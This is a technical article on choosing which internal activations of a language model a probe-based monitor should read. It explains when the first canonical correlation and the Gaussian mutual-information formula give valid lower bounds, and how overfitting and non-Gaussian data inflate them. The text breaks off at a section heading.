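# Ranking a model's internal activations by the first canonical correlation: when it gives a valid lower bound on mutual information, and when non-Gaussian data break it

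## The task: choosing which activations to watch

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They contain information about many properties a developer would like to know, such as whether the network is about to answer correctly or whether a user's request is malicious. A monitor is a small program that reads some activations while the network runs and estimates one such property, called the target.

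Anyone who builds a monitor must first choose which activations it will read. A large model has hundreds of thousands of candidates, the monitor can read only some of them, and the target's value is known only for a labelled sample of inputs. One way to choose is to score each candidate by its first canonical correlation with the target, ρ₁, and treat −½ log(1 − ρ₁²) as a lower bound on the mutual information between them. This bound holds for Gaussian data but can far exceed the true mutual information for other data, and neither activations nor labels are reliably Gaussian.

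### Candidates, target and sample

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Inside each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons, which each output a single number, transform it further. A candidate signal can be the output of one neuron, the output of one head, or the whole vector that leaves a layer.

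Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers, with a vector of 4,096 numbers after each and 14,336 neurons within each. That makes about 590,000 activations per token. Storing them all at two bytes each would take about 12 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Reading a few of them takes almost no extra compute, since the model has already computed them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) read just one layer from the middle of the model.

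The running example uses 2,000 mathematics problems. The model attempts each one ten times, and the target is its success rate, the share of attempts it gets right. Measuring this requires the model to write 20,000 solutions, so a monitor that predicts the success rate from the prompt alone would be useful. The candidates, all read at the last token of the prompt, are the 32 layers, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the roughly 459,000 neurons, each a single number.

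The usual tool for such predictions is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) has almost exactly this set-up, with a continuous success rate as the target and a separate probe for every pair of layer and token position. It fits the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies the same technique to difficulty scores at every layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B. The probe in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) takes only selected neurons as input, and *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) contrasts fitting one probe to each attention head with fitting one to the joined outputs of all heads in a layer.

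With only 32 layers to compare, a builder could train a probe on each and keep the best, but which probe is best depends on the metric. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* evaluates its probes by rank correlation when the target is a success rate, and by the area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a score separates two classes) when the target is a yes-or-no label. A rank correlation of 0.6 can't be compared with an area of 0.8, but mutual information puts both kinds of result on one scale.

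### Information as a score

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a target Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A success rate over ten attempts has eleven possible values. If all eleven are equally common, the entropy is log 11, or 2.40 nats; if the model solves every problem every time, it is zero.

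The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns X. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

A neuron that reduces the average uncertainty about the success rate from 2.40 to 1.90 nats therefore carries 0.50 nats of information about it. For continuous variables, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. Mutual information also equals the average of log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], which compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent.

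Mutual information has two properties that suit it to ranking activations. First, it doesn't depend on the variables' units. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger prove this in *Estimating Mutual Information* by showing that a smooth, invertible change of scale multiplies the joint density and the single-variable densities by the same factors, which cancel in the ratio. This matters because neurons differ so much in typical magnitude that *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* normalises them before it trains its probe. Second, mutual information measures dependence of any shape, and is zero only when the two variables are independent. For example, if a neuron is strongly active on the easiest and hardest problems and quiet in between, its correlation with the success rate could be zero, while its mutual information with the success rate would be large.

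Ranking layers by total mutual information also has a drawback, because the raw input would score at least as high as any layer. The activations of one layer, taken over all tokens, determine those of the next, and by the data-processing inequality, no function of a variable can carry more information about a target than the variable itself. A builder wants information that a simple monitor can extract, so a lower bound computed through a linear projection may be a better guide than the full quantity.

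The full quantity is also very hard to measure. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain why in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. If each variable has range A and the finest detail in the joint density has size a, an accurate estimate needs many more than (A/a)^K samples, where K is the number of dimensions of signal and target together. For one layer and one success rate, K is 4,097. Even if every dimension had only two distinguishable regions, the required sample size would have more than 1,200 digits, and only 2,000 problems are available. Many traditional methods fail beyond about ten dimensions.

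*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) supports this with tests of several kinds of estimator on data whose true mutual information is known. On images compressed to 16 numbers, the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues came within about 0.01 nats of the true value at every level up to 2.3 nats. On versions with 512 numbers, it did not finish within the time limit. No method was best in every test, and compressing the data first helped even estimators built on neural networks. The paper also cites a general limit on lower bounds that make no assumptions about the distribution. With N samples, such a bound cannot, with high confidence, exceed the order of log N. For 2,000 problems log N is 7.6, so for a target with at most 2.40 nats of entropy, dimension is a more pressing difficulty than this limit.

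Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained reliable direct estimates for 500-dimensional variables from as few as 256 samples, using neural networks and a set of consistency checks. Their method assumes that the two variables are related through a small number of underlying dimensions. That is plausible for a single success rate, but the builder would have to train and check networks for each candidate layer, so a first pass that takes less work is worth having.

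### The first canonical correlation

The correlation of two scalars U and V is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a straight line describes their relation. Canonical correlation extends the idea to vectors. Given a signal x and a target y, take a weighted sum of the components of each, and choose the weights a and b that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

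ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(aᵀx, bᵀy).

The pair of sums with the highest correlation are the first canonical projections. The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced the method in 1936 (Karakasis and Saad, 2026, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*). In one of his examples, he used school tests to find the combination of reading speed and reading power that correlated most strongly with a combination of arithmetic speed and arithmetic power.

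In the running example the target is one number, so b only rescales it, and ρ₁ is the correlation between the success rate and its best linear prediction from the layer. This is the score of an ideal linear probe. For a single neuron, ρ₁ is the absolute value of the neuron's ordinary correlation with the success rate. A target with several components has further canonical correlations ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, each from a pair of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

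When signal and target are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of their components is normally distributed, these correlations determine the mutual information, which equals −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²). For a scalar target the sum has only its first term, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 0.05 nats, 0.6 to 0.22 and 0.9 to 0.83. This value increases with ρ₁, so it ranks candidates in the same order as ρ₁ does and adds only an interpretation of the score as an amount of information.

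Karakasis and Saad also note that ρ₁ stays the same under any invertible linear change of the signal or the target. Invertible nonlinear changes can alter ρ₁ but not mutual information, and this difference causes most of the problems with the formula.

### Where the selection method comes from

The idea of choosing what to observe by a bound built on canonical projections comes from a problem with physical sensors. In *Approximate Computational Approaches for Bayesian Sensor Placement in High Dimensions*, Lin, Chowdhury and colleagues (2017) simulated a chemical leak from a six-kilometre pipeline in a 10 by 20 kilometre area. The location of the leak along the pipeline and the wind direction were unknown. Before any leak happened, they had to decide where to place three sensors that would take a reading every minute for half an hour.

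Ideally, one would put the sensors where their readings have the highest mutual information with the two unknowns. But three sensors produce about ninety readings, too many for a direct estimate. Lin and colleagues therefore relied on the data-processing inequality, applied to both sides at once:

I(x;y) ≥ I(aᵀx; bᵀy).

Any weights a and b give a valid lower bound, and they used those of the first canonical projections, hoping to keep as much of the dependence as possible. They simulated 1,000 leaks and placed the first sensor at the location with the highest bound. With that sensor fixed, they looked for the second location that did best together with the first, and then chose the third the same way. Their search routine concentrated on promising locations, so they did not have to evaluate the whole map.

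They compared the result with 20 random placements under 50 different initial conditions, each a combination of leak location and wind direction. Their three sensors left less uncertainty about the unknowns than most of the random placements, and reduced it faster. This is encouraging, but random placement is a weak baseline, and the trial did not include another scoring method.

For activations, the candidate signals replace the sensor locations, and the success rate replaces the leak. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) already ranked neurons by a lower bound on their information about grammatical properties of words. It computed the bound from the probabilities that a probe assigns to each label.

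### Two procedures that are easy to confuse

Lin and colleagues did not put ρ₁ into the Gaussian formula. They used canonical correlation only to find the weights. Once they had the two projected scalars, they estimated the mutual information of that pair with the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues, which works as follows. Plot the N samples as points in a plane. For each point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, then count how many points lie within that distance along the horizontal axis alone (n₁) and along the vertical axis alone (n₂). The estimate is

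ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large arguments. If the two scalars are independent, many points that are close on one axis are far away on the other, so the counts are high and the estimate is near zero. Strong dependence makes the counts small and the estimate large. Nothing in this calculation requires a Gaussian distribution. It does need enough samples, and its result can land above the true value by chance.

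The other procedure skips this step and inserts the correlations into the formula. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, describes it as a way to score observations of gas clouds. The paper states that the procedure assumes joint normality and that, if this assumption fails, the estimate may be biased even with unlimited data.

That bias can be upward or downward. Cubing one of two jointly Gaussian scalars with correlation 0.9 leaves their mutual information at 0.83 nats, because cubing is invertible, but it lowers their correlation to 0.70, so the formula gives 0.33 nats. Abdelaleem and colleagues saw the formula fail on cubed data in their simulations. An underestimate is still a valid lower bound, although it may rank a good candidate too low.

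The formula can also overestimate mutual information, which is a worse error. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) gives an example. In a version with specific numbers, two variables both equal exactly 1 in 99% of cases, and in the remaining 1% they are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The rare cases pull both variables away from 1 together, so the correlation is 0.99 and the formula gives 1.96 nats. Within each group, however, the variables are independent, so one provides information about the other only by indicating which group a case belongs to. The entropy of group membership is 0.056 nats, and the mutual information can't exceed that, so the supposed lower bound is at least 35 times the true value.

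The confusion can be traced to two papers. The paper by Kraskov and colleagues that supplied the nearest-neighbour method has an incorrect proof in its appendix that the Gaussian formula is a lower bound for any distribution. Grassberger, a co-author, withdrew the claim with Foster six years after publication because the supposed minimum in the proof was in general only a saddle point. Lin and colleagues print the Gaussian formula next to their own method to explain why canonical projections are a sensible choice, and a quick reader could mistake the formula for the method.

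Written as a chain, the two procedures are

I(x;y) ≥ I(aᵀx; bᵀy) ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ₁²).

The first inequality holds for all data, and Lin and colleagues needed only that one. The Gaussian formula adds the second, which holds if each of the two projected scalars is normally distributed. There is no particular reason to expect that of an unprocessed activation or a yes-or-no label.

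## Computing the first canonical correlation from a sample of activations

Both procedures begin with the canonical projections, which the builder must estimate from a limited number of labelled prompts. A layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations but the sample has only 2,000 problems, so the estimated correlation is perfect even when the layer contains no information about the target.

### Preparing the sample

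The input is a table in which each row holds the activations and target value for one problem. A prompt has many tokens, so whoever builds the table must decide which token's activations to use. The running example uses the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole problem. Another option is pooling, which averages each activation over all tokens and suits properties that can appear anywhere in a text. The same method has to be used for every prompt.

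Next, the builder splits the problems into a part for fitting the weights and a part for testing them. In the running example, the builder sets aside 400 problems for a final check and divides the other 1,600 into five folds. Each fold in turn is used to test weights fitted on the other four. Reworded versions of a problem, or several tokens from one prompt, all belong in the same fold. Otherwise the weights can score well on the test because it includes problems they were fitted to. *Multivariate associations of motor performance, sleep quality, depressive symptoms, and grey matter*, a study of brain anatomy and behaviour, applies the same rule to people by always keeping family members together.

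Noise in the target limits the score. A success rate over ten attempts only estimates the model's true chance of solving the problem. If those true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect predictor of them would have a correlation of only 0.91 with the measured rates. The noise lowers all candidates' scores by the same factor, so it does not change their order.

### Finding the weights

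The builder first centres the data by subtracting each column's mean, and then computes three covariance matrices: Σx among the activations, Σy among the components of the target, and Σxy between the two. The correlation of two weighted sums is

corr(aᵀx, bᵀy) = aᵀΣxy b / √(aᵀΣx a · bᵀΣy b).

The denominator makes this awkward to maximise. Whitening removes it by changing to coordinates in which all components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With c = Σx^(1/2) a and d = Σy^(1/2) b, the correlation becomes cᵀTd / (|c||d|), where

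T = Σx^(−1/2) Σxy Σy^(−1/2).

The maximum of this ratio is ρ₁, and it equals the largest singular value of T, which any linear-algebra library computes. The matching singular vectors give c and d, and a = Σx^(−1/2) c converts c back into weights on the original activations. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024) set out this form of the calculation in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*.

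Here is a case small enough to work by hand, with two neurons and four problems:

| Problem | Neuron A | Neuron B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The column means are 3, 1 and 0.5. After centring, neuron A has variance 2, neuron B has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The success rate has variance 0.08, covariance 0.2 with A and covariance 0 with B. Writing matrices row by row, Σx is [2, 1; 1, 1] and Σx^(−1/2) is [2, −1; −1, 3] divided by √5. Multiplying this by the covariances (0.2, 0) and dividing by √0.08 gives T = (0.63, −0.32). T has one column, so its only singular value is its length, 0.71. Converting back gives weights proportional to (1, −1), so the best weighted sum is A − B.

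Neuron A alone has a correlation of 0.5 with the success rate, and neuron B alone has zero. B still helps because it is correlated with a part of A that is unrelated to success, so subtracting B removes that part. The best group of neurons may therefore not be the ones with the best individual scores.

When the target is a scalar, T is a single column with squared length σxyᵀ Σx⁻¹ σxy / σy², where σxy is the column of covariances with the target and σy² is the target's variance. This ratio is also R², the share of the target's variance that an ordinary linear regression with weights Σx⁻¹σxy explains. So ρ₁ equals the multiple correlation R, and a regression can replace the singular value decomposition. For a single neuron, ρ₁ reduces to |σxy| / (σx σy), the absolute Pearson correlation.

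### How fitting creates correlation

An R² of 0.5, as in the small example, looks respectable. But two neurons with no relation to the success rate would reach an average R² of 2/3 on four problems. In general, p activations unrelated to the target have an expected R² of

p / (n − 1)

on the n examples used for fitting. To see why, treat the n centred target values as a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The weighted sums of p activations fill a p-dimensional part of that space, and R² is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in that part. If the target is unrelated to the activations, no direction is more likely than another, so the average share is p / (n − 1). This doesn't require Gaussian data: averaged over every possible shuffling of the target values, the result is exact.

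With 4,096 activations and 5,000 examples, the expected R² is 0.82, which the Gaussian formula converts to 0.86 nats even though the true mutual information is zero. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that, for a Gaussian target, R² follows an exact beta distribution, whose standard deviation here is only 0.008. All 32 layers would therefore score about 0.82, and so would a second sample of 5,000 prompts, so repeating the measurement would not reveal the error. *ExplainIt!* (2019), a paper on finding the causes of faults in computer systems, illustrates the same effect with 100 simulated data sets of 1,000 rows and 500 unrelated predictors, for which the expected R² is 0.5.

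Once there are as many activations as examples, the fit is perfect and every sample canonical correlation equals 1, as Wells and colleagues note. A theorem in *Contrastive Proxy Forests* (2026) covers the general case. If the signal and the target together have more independent dimensions than the centred sample, the number of correlations equal to 1 is at least the excess, for every data set. In the running example, all 32 layers would score 1 on the 1,600 problems, and the formula would give infinite information for each.

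Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) found this problem in real data in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*. They repeated a well-known study's analysis on a new group of 187 patients, relating 150 measures of brain connectivity to 17 symptoms. The first canonical correlation was 0.99 on the patients used for fitting but averaged 0.07 on patients left out. The Gaussian formula converts these correlations to 1.96 and 0.002 nats, respectively.

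### Ridge, principal components and held-out data

Much of the inflation comes from the whitening step. Whitening divides each direction of the data by its standard deviation, so directions in which the activations barely vary end up counting as much as the main ones, noise included. Ridge regularisation limits this by replacing Σx with

(1 − c) Σx + c I,

where I is the identity matrix and c lies between 0 and 1. At c = 0 the method is unchanged, and at c = 1 it looks for the largest covariance instead of the largest correlation. For a scalar target, this amounts to the ridge regression that many linear probes already use. The added term treats all activations alike, so it makes sense to scale each one to variance 1 first.

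Keeping only the principal components of the activations with the most variance is a cruder way to do the same thing. With 40 components and 1,600 problems, the expected R² of an unrelated target falls to 0.025, or 0.013 nats. Principal components don't require labels, so the builder can compute them from many more prompts than the model has attempted to solve. However, the target may depend on a direction with little variance, which this step would discard.

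*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, by Umar and Laio (2026), shows how unreliable an unregularised fit can be. They trained pairs of linear networks on independent samples from the same source and derived the correlation between the two networks' learned weights. When the sample size equals the number of inputs, that correlation is zero. For a target that is half signal and half noise, their formula gives a correlation of 0.18 with 5,000 examples and 4,096 inputs, and 0.80 with five examples per input. When there are fewer examples than inputs, adding data can make the weights less consistent. The derivation assumes uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, but they saw the same dip in nonlinear networks trained on real data.

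Ridge and principal components reduce the inflation but don't show how much is left. The singular value from a ridge calculation is also not a correlation, so it doesn't belong in the Gaussian formula. Fixing the weights a and b and then computing the ordinary correlation of aᵀx and bᵀy on held-out problems solves both issues. Poor weights loosen the lower bound from the projections but don't invalidate it, since it holds for any a and b.

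Suppose the true ρ₁ is 0.71, which corresponds to 0.35 nats for Gaussian data. An unregularised regression with 4,096 activations and 5,000 examples would give a correlation of about 0.95 in-sample (1.20 nats) and 0.30 on held-out data (0.05 nats). Both are far from the true value, but only the held-out figure stays below it, as a lower bound must, and better regularisation would raise that figure. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) likewise found that cross-validated correlations were too low by about as much as in-sample ones were too high. Held-out estimates therefore put whole layers at a disadvantage against single neurons, which have only one weight to fit.

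Some details matter in practice:

- The builder should choose c, or the number of components, within the fitting folds, by a second round of cross-validation. In simulations modelled on data about gut bacteria, Wells and colleagues found that penalties chosen by cross-validation were usually close to the best possible.
- A negative held-out correlation should count as zero. The formula squares its input, so it would otherwise treat a failed prediction as information.
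- Held-out scores have sampling error too. With 400 problems and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% range is roughly 0.54 to 0.66, or 0.17 to 0.29 nats, and extreme activation values can widen it.

### How many examples are enough

Most published guidance comes from neuroimaging, where researchers relate many brain measurements to many measures of behaviour. Introductory texts cited by Dinga and colleagues recommend between 10 and 42 people per variable. Helmer and colleagues simulated Gaussian data to find the sample size that gives a 90% chance of detecting the relation and at most 10% error in the correlation and the weights. For a true correlation of 0.3, they needed about 50 samples per feature, counting the features on both sides. By this standard, a full layer and a success rate would need about 205,000 problems, and therefore about two million solutions. A sample of 1,600 problems would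 be enough for 31 principal components and the success rate.

They also collected 100 canonical correlations from 31 publications. The number of samples per feature alone predicted the published values with an R² of 0.83, although the studies covered different data and questions. This suggests the reported correlations reflected the size of the study more than any relation between brain and behaviour.

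Two studies tested stability by drawing repeated subsamples from large data sets. In *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared random halves of a group of 936 people. Results agreed between halves even with fewer than two people per brain variable when the correlation was about 0.89, but were unreliable with more than ten people per variable when it was about 0.65. In *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) used 205 variables from the UK Biobank, a British health database. With 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00 in-sample and −0.03 on new people. They concluded that about 500 people are enough for replicable results.

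That is only 2.4 people per variable, far below 50, but the two figures use different standards. Wang and colleagues asked when the correlation on new people exceeds chance. Among healthy participants, that correlation was 0.15 with 487 people and 0.27 with the largest sample, so a correlation can be replicable and still be little more than half of what a larger sample would give.

Ranking falls somewhere between these standards because it requires a reasonably accurate correlation but not accurate weights. Wells and colleagues found that high correlations are easier to recover than the directions behind them. Targets with many components are harder than a single success rate, which needs no weights fitted on the target side. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) describes a threshold below which the largest sample correlation looks like noise and the estimated directions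 are nearly perpendicular to the true ones. In its example of 1,000 variables on one side, 1,500 on the other and 8,000 samples, the threshold is a true correlation of about 0.43. In *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations*, Ma and Yang (2021) prove that such a threshold exists, provided extreme values are not too frequent.

The same difficulties affect centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA's value for unrelated networks grows with the number of activations relative to the number of inputs. Using 1,024 pairs of images and texts, they re-examined a claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. The correlation between CKA and the language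 model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after they corrected for chance similarity. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that compares only which inputs are nearest neighbours, because that measure's chance level does not depend on the number of activations.

Sampling too few neurons has a different effect from sampling too few inputs. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) finds that CKA falls as fewer neurons are recorded, and becomes completely misleading when there are very few. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) describes uncorrected CKA as heavily biased when both inputs and neurons are scarce. Having too few neurons is mostly a concern for brain recordings, because a model's builder can read every activation.

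*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) attributes part of the problem to normalisation. CKA has no unbiased estimator, and any measure that divides by the scale of the activations needs more data because that scale must also be estimated from the sample. The paper's alternative omits the division and was more accurate with few recordings. Canonical correlation normalises every direction separately, so it has even more scales to estimate. However, a score without normalisation would change with a neuron's units, and the builder could no longer convert it into information.

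### Choosing among many candidates

A single neuron has one weight, so it can hardly overfit. Across 1,000 examples, an irrelevant neuron typically has a correlation of about 0.03 with the target. But the best of M independent, irrelevant candidates on n examples has a correlation of roughly √(2 log M / n). The 32 layer vectors of LLaMA-3.1-8B contain 131,072 numbers, so even if all of them were irrelevant and independent, the best would reach about 0.15. The highest correlation grows very slowly with M, but *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) points out that it can get close to 1 if M keeps growing while n stays the same.

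In the running example, with roughly 459,000 neurons and 1,600 problems, the best irrelevant neuron would have a sample correlation of about 0.12. By the Gaussian formula, that is 0.007 nats, which is negligible next to the false 0.86 nats from fitting a whole layer. Choosing the best single neuron is therefore a problem mainly when all the real signals are weak.

Overfitting becomes serious when the builder selects neurons and then fits a probe to them on the same problems. If the best 150 are selected from 459,000 independent, irrelevant neurons, each has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the success rate, but a regression on all 150 would reach an in-sample correlation of about 0.78, or 0.47 nats. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) studies a closely related quantity, the correlation between a target and the best combination of a few variables out of many unrelated ones, and uses a bootstrap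 to put an upper limit on it. Dinga and colleagues had also selected their variables this way, keeping the best 150 of 37,675 connectivity measures. A standard significance test that ignored the selection gave p < 0.0001.

Testing on held-out problems doesn't help if those problems influenced the selection. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) measured this effect for companies that choose a quick proxy for a slow business metric. It scored each selection rule by the rank correlation between the rule's ratings of the candidates and how well the candidates then performed. The baseline rule scored 0.562 when the same data were used to rate the candidates and to measure their performance, and 0.249 when separate data were used.

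A permutation test shows whether the best candidate stands out from chance. The builder shuffles the target values across problems, which destroys any real relation, repeats the entire procedure and records the highest score among all candidates. After K shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles whose highest score is at least the observed one) / (K + 1).

Gröger and colleagues, who used 200 shuffles, stress that each shuffle must apply to all layers at once. This preserves the correlations between layers, so the test accounts for candidates that are near-duplicates of each other. "The entire procedure" includes selecting neurons and choosing the penalty. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) specifies that it also includes refitting the model. When Dinga and colleagues included their selection step in the shuffles, the p-value for the correlation of 0.99 rose to 0.64.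 For single neurons, the test takes little compute because each shuffle requires one multiplication of the activation table by the shuffled target.

Shuffling assumes that the rows are interchangeable. If the sample contains several versions of each problem, the builder has to shuffle whole problems and keep the versions together. Using regression to remove the effect of prompt length from both activations and target also violates the assumption, because it makes the rows depend on each other. A simple shuffle then produces too many false positives. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020) identify this problem in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* and provide a transformation of the data that restores a valid test. They also show that simple shuffling works only for the first canonical correlation, which is the only one the score uses.

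A low p-value means at least one candidate is related to the target. It doesn't measure how strong the relation is, and the winning score is still too high on average. To get an unbiased estimate, the builder takes, say, the 20 best candidates, keeps their weights fixed and scores them on the 400 problems set aside at the start. Reporting all 20 new scores avoids a second round of selection.

A bootstrap then gives each of these scores a margin of error. The builder draws 400 problems from the 400 with replacement, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The builder must draw whole prompts, with all their tokens and variants, because treating related rows as independent makes the interval too narrow. The weights must also stay fixed. If the builder refitted them on each resample, copies of the same problem could land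 in both the fitting and the test part and inflate the correlation again.

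## From correlation to information: what has to be Gaussian

Held-out testing removes the inflation from fitting weights, but it measures correlation rather than information. Two inequalities connect the correlation to the mutual information, and only the second, the Gaussian formula, needs an assumption. A Gaussian target is enough, which is a weaker assumption than many papers state, but without it the formula can exceed the true mutual information by any factor.

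### From a layer to a weighted sum

Let X be the activations, Y the target, and U = aᵀX and V = bᵀY their projections. Because U is a function of X, someone who knows X learns nothing more from U. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(X;Y) = I(U;Y) + I(X;Y|U).

The last term is the information about Y that X still offers to someone who already knows U. It can't be negative, so I(X;Y) ≥ I(U;Y). The same argument on the target side gives I(U;Y) ≥ I(U;V), and together they yield

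I(X;Y) ≥ I(aᵀX; bᵀY).

This proof doesn't use linearity, so the same inequality holds for the output of a nonlinear probe, which is also a function of the activations. For a scalar target, information can be lost only on the activation side.

### When everything is Gaussian

For continuous variables, differential entropy h takes the place of the entropy H, with I(X;Y) = h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y). A Gaussian vector with d components and covariance matrix Σ has differential entropy ½ log[(2πe)^d |Σ|], where |Σ| is the determinant. For jointly Gaussian X and Y, the constants cancel and leave

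I_Gauss = ½ log( |Σx| |Σy| / |Σ| ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of X and Y together. Whitening both sides doesn't change this ratio. Afterwards |Σx| and |Σy| equal 1, and |Σ| is the product of the factors 1 − ρᵢ² over all canonical correlations. That gives

I_Gauss = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²).

No term of this sum is negative, so the ρ₁ term alone is a lower bound on the sum. Suppose the target has two components, such as the success rate and the length of the solution, and the canonical correlations are 0.6 and 0.5. The full sum is 0.37 nats, of which the first term contributes 0.22. For a scalar target, the first term is the whole sum, so the best linear probe captures all the information the layer contains about the target.

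### The exact error of the formula

With real data, we have to correct for what covariances leave out. The non-Gaussianity J(X) measures how far X is from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is the average of log[p(x)/g(x)] under the true density p, where g is the Gaussian density. It is zero if X is Gaussian and positive otherwise.

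The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance, which p and g share. It follows that J(X) = h(X_G) − h(X), where X_G is the matching Gaussian. In other words, J(X) is the amount by which the entropy of X falls short of the Gaussian's. Substituting this for each of the three entropies in the mutual information gives an identity:

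I(X;Y) = I_Gauss + J(X,Y) − J(X) − J(Y).

Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, derived a decomposition of this kind for separating mixed signals into independent sources. One part measures correlation and the other measures non-Gaussianity.

The identity settles when I_Gauss is a lower bound: exactly when the joint non-Gaussianity J(X,Y) is at least J(X) + J(Y). Four pairs of scalars show the possible outcomes, with all values in nats:

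| Pair | I_Gauss | J(X,Y) | J(X) | J(Y) | True information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 0.144 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.9, then X cubed | 0.333 | 2.023 | 1.526 | 0 | 0.830 |
| Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, correlation 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.432 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.186 |
| Two clusters, one of them rare | 1.916 | 4.984 | 3.446 | 3.446 | 0.008 |

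The formula is exact for the first pair, too low for the cubed and Student-t pairs, and far too high for the two clusters.

The size of a possible overstatement also has a limit. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2016), in *Almost Perfect Privacy for Additive Gaussian Privacy Filters*, study how much a noisy version of some data reveals about a private variable, and they write the identity in a conditional form. In that form, the difference J(X,Y) − J(X) appears as an average divergence between two conditional distributions of Y given X, the true one and the Gaussian one. A divergence can't be negative, so J(X,Y) is at least J(X), and by symmetry at least J(Y). Therefore

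I(X;Y) ≥ I_Gauss − J(Y),

and the same holds with J(X) in place of J(Y). The formula can overstate the information by at most the smaller of the two.

For a target spread evenly over an interval, J(Y) is 0.18 nats. The formula gives 0.22 nats for a correlation of 0.6 with such a target, but only 0.05 nats are guaranteed. The correction J(Y) is the same for all candidates, so it lowers every guarantee without changing their order. It is useless for a yes-or-no label, which has no density and therefore infinite J(Y).

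### One Gaussian side is enough

If the target is Gaussian, J(Y) is zero and the correction vanishes. In *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error*, Bowsher and Voliotis (2014) prove that, for two vectors of any dimension, I_Gauss is a lower bound on the mutual information when one vector is multivariate normal and the variances are finite. The other vector doesn't have to be Gaussian.

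The bound has a short direct proof when the target is scalar, and the proof also shows where the bound loses information. Let the target Y be Gaussian with variance σ², and let U be any function of the activations with finite variance.

1. After one learns that U = u, some variance of Y remains. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so h(Y|U=u) ≤ ½ log[2πe Var(Y|U=u)].
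2. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Averaging over u gives h(Y|U) ≤ ½ log[2πe E Var(Y|U)].
3. The quantity E Var(Y|U) is the mean squared error of the best possible predictor of Y from U. The best linear predictor has an error of (1 − ρ²)σ², and it can't beat the best possible one. Hence h(Y|U) ≤ ½ log[2πe (1 − ρ²)σ²].
4. Since Y is Gaussian, h(Y) = ½ log(2πeσ²). Subtracting h(Y|U) leaves I(U;Y) ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²).

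Only step 4 uses the Gaussian assumption. The proof assumes no particular distribution for U, which can be skewed, heavy-tailed, or even partly discrete, as it is for a neuron that outputs exactly zero on most prompts. U must have finite variance, because the correlation would otherwise be undefined.

All the candidates share one target, so the builder only needs to check that target's distribution, not every candidate's. If the target is Gaussian, the formula gives a valid lower bound for every candidate. If it is a continuous scalar but not Gaussian, the builder can make it Gaussian by transforming its ranks. The success rate has only eleven possible values, so no invertible transformation can make it Gaussian.

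#### A tighter bound from nonlinear prediction

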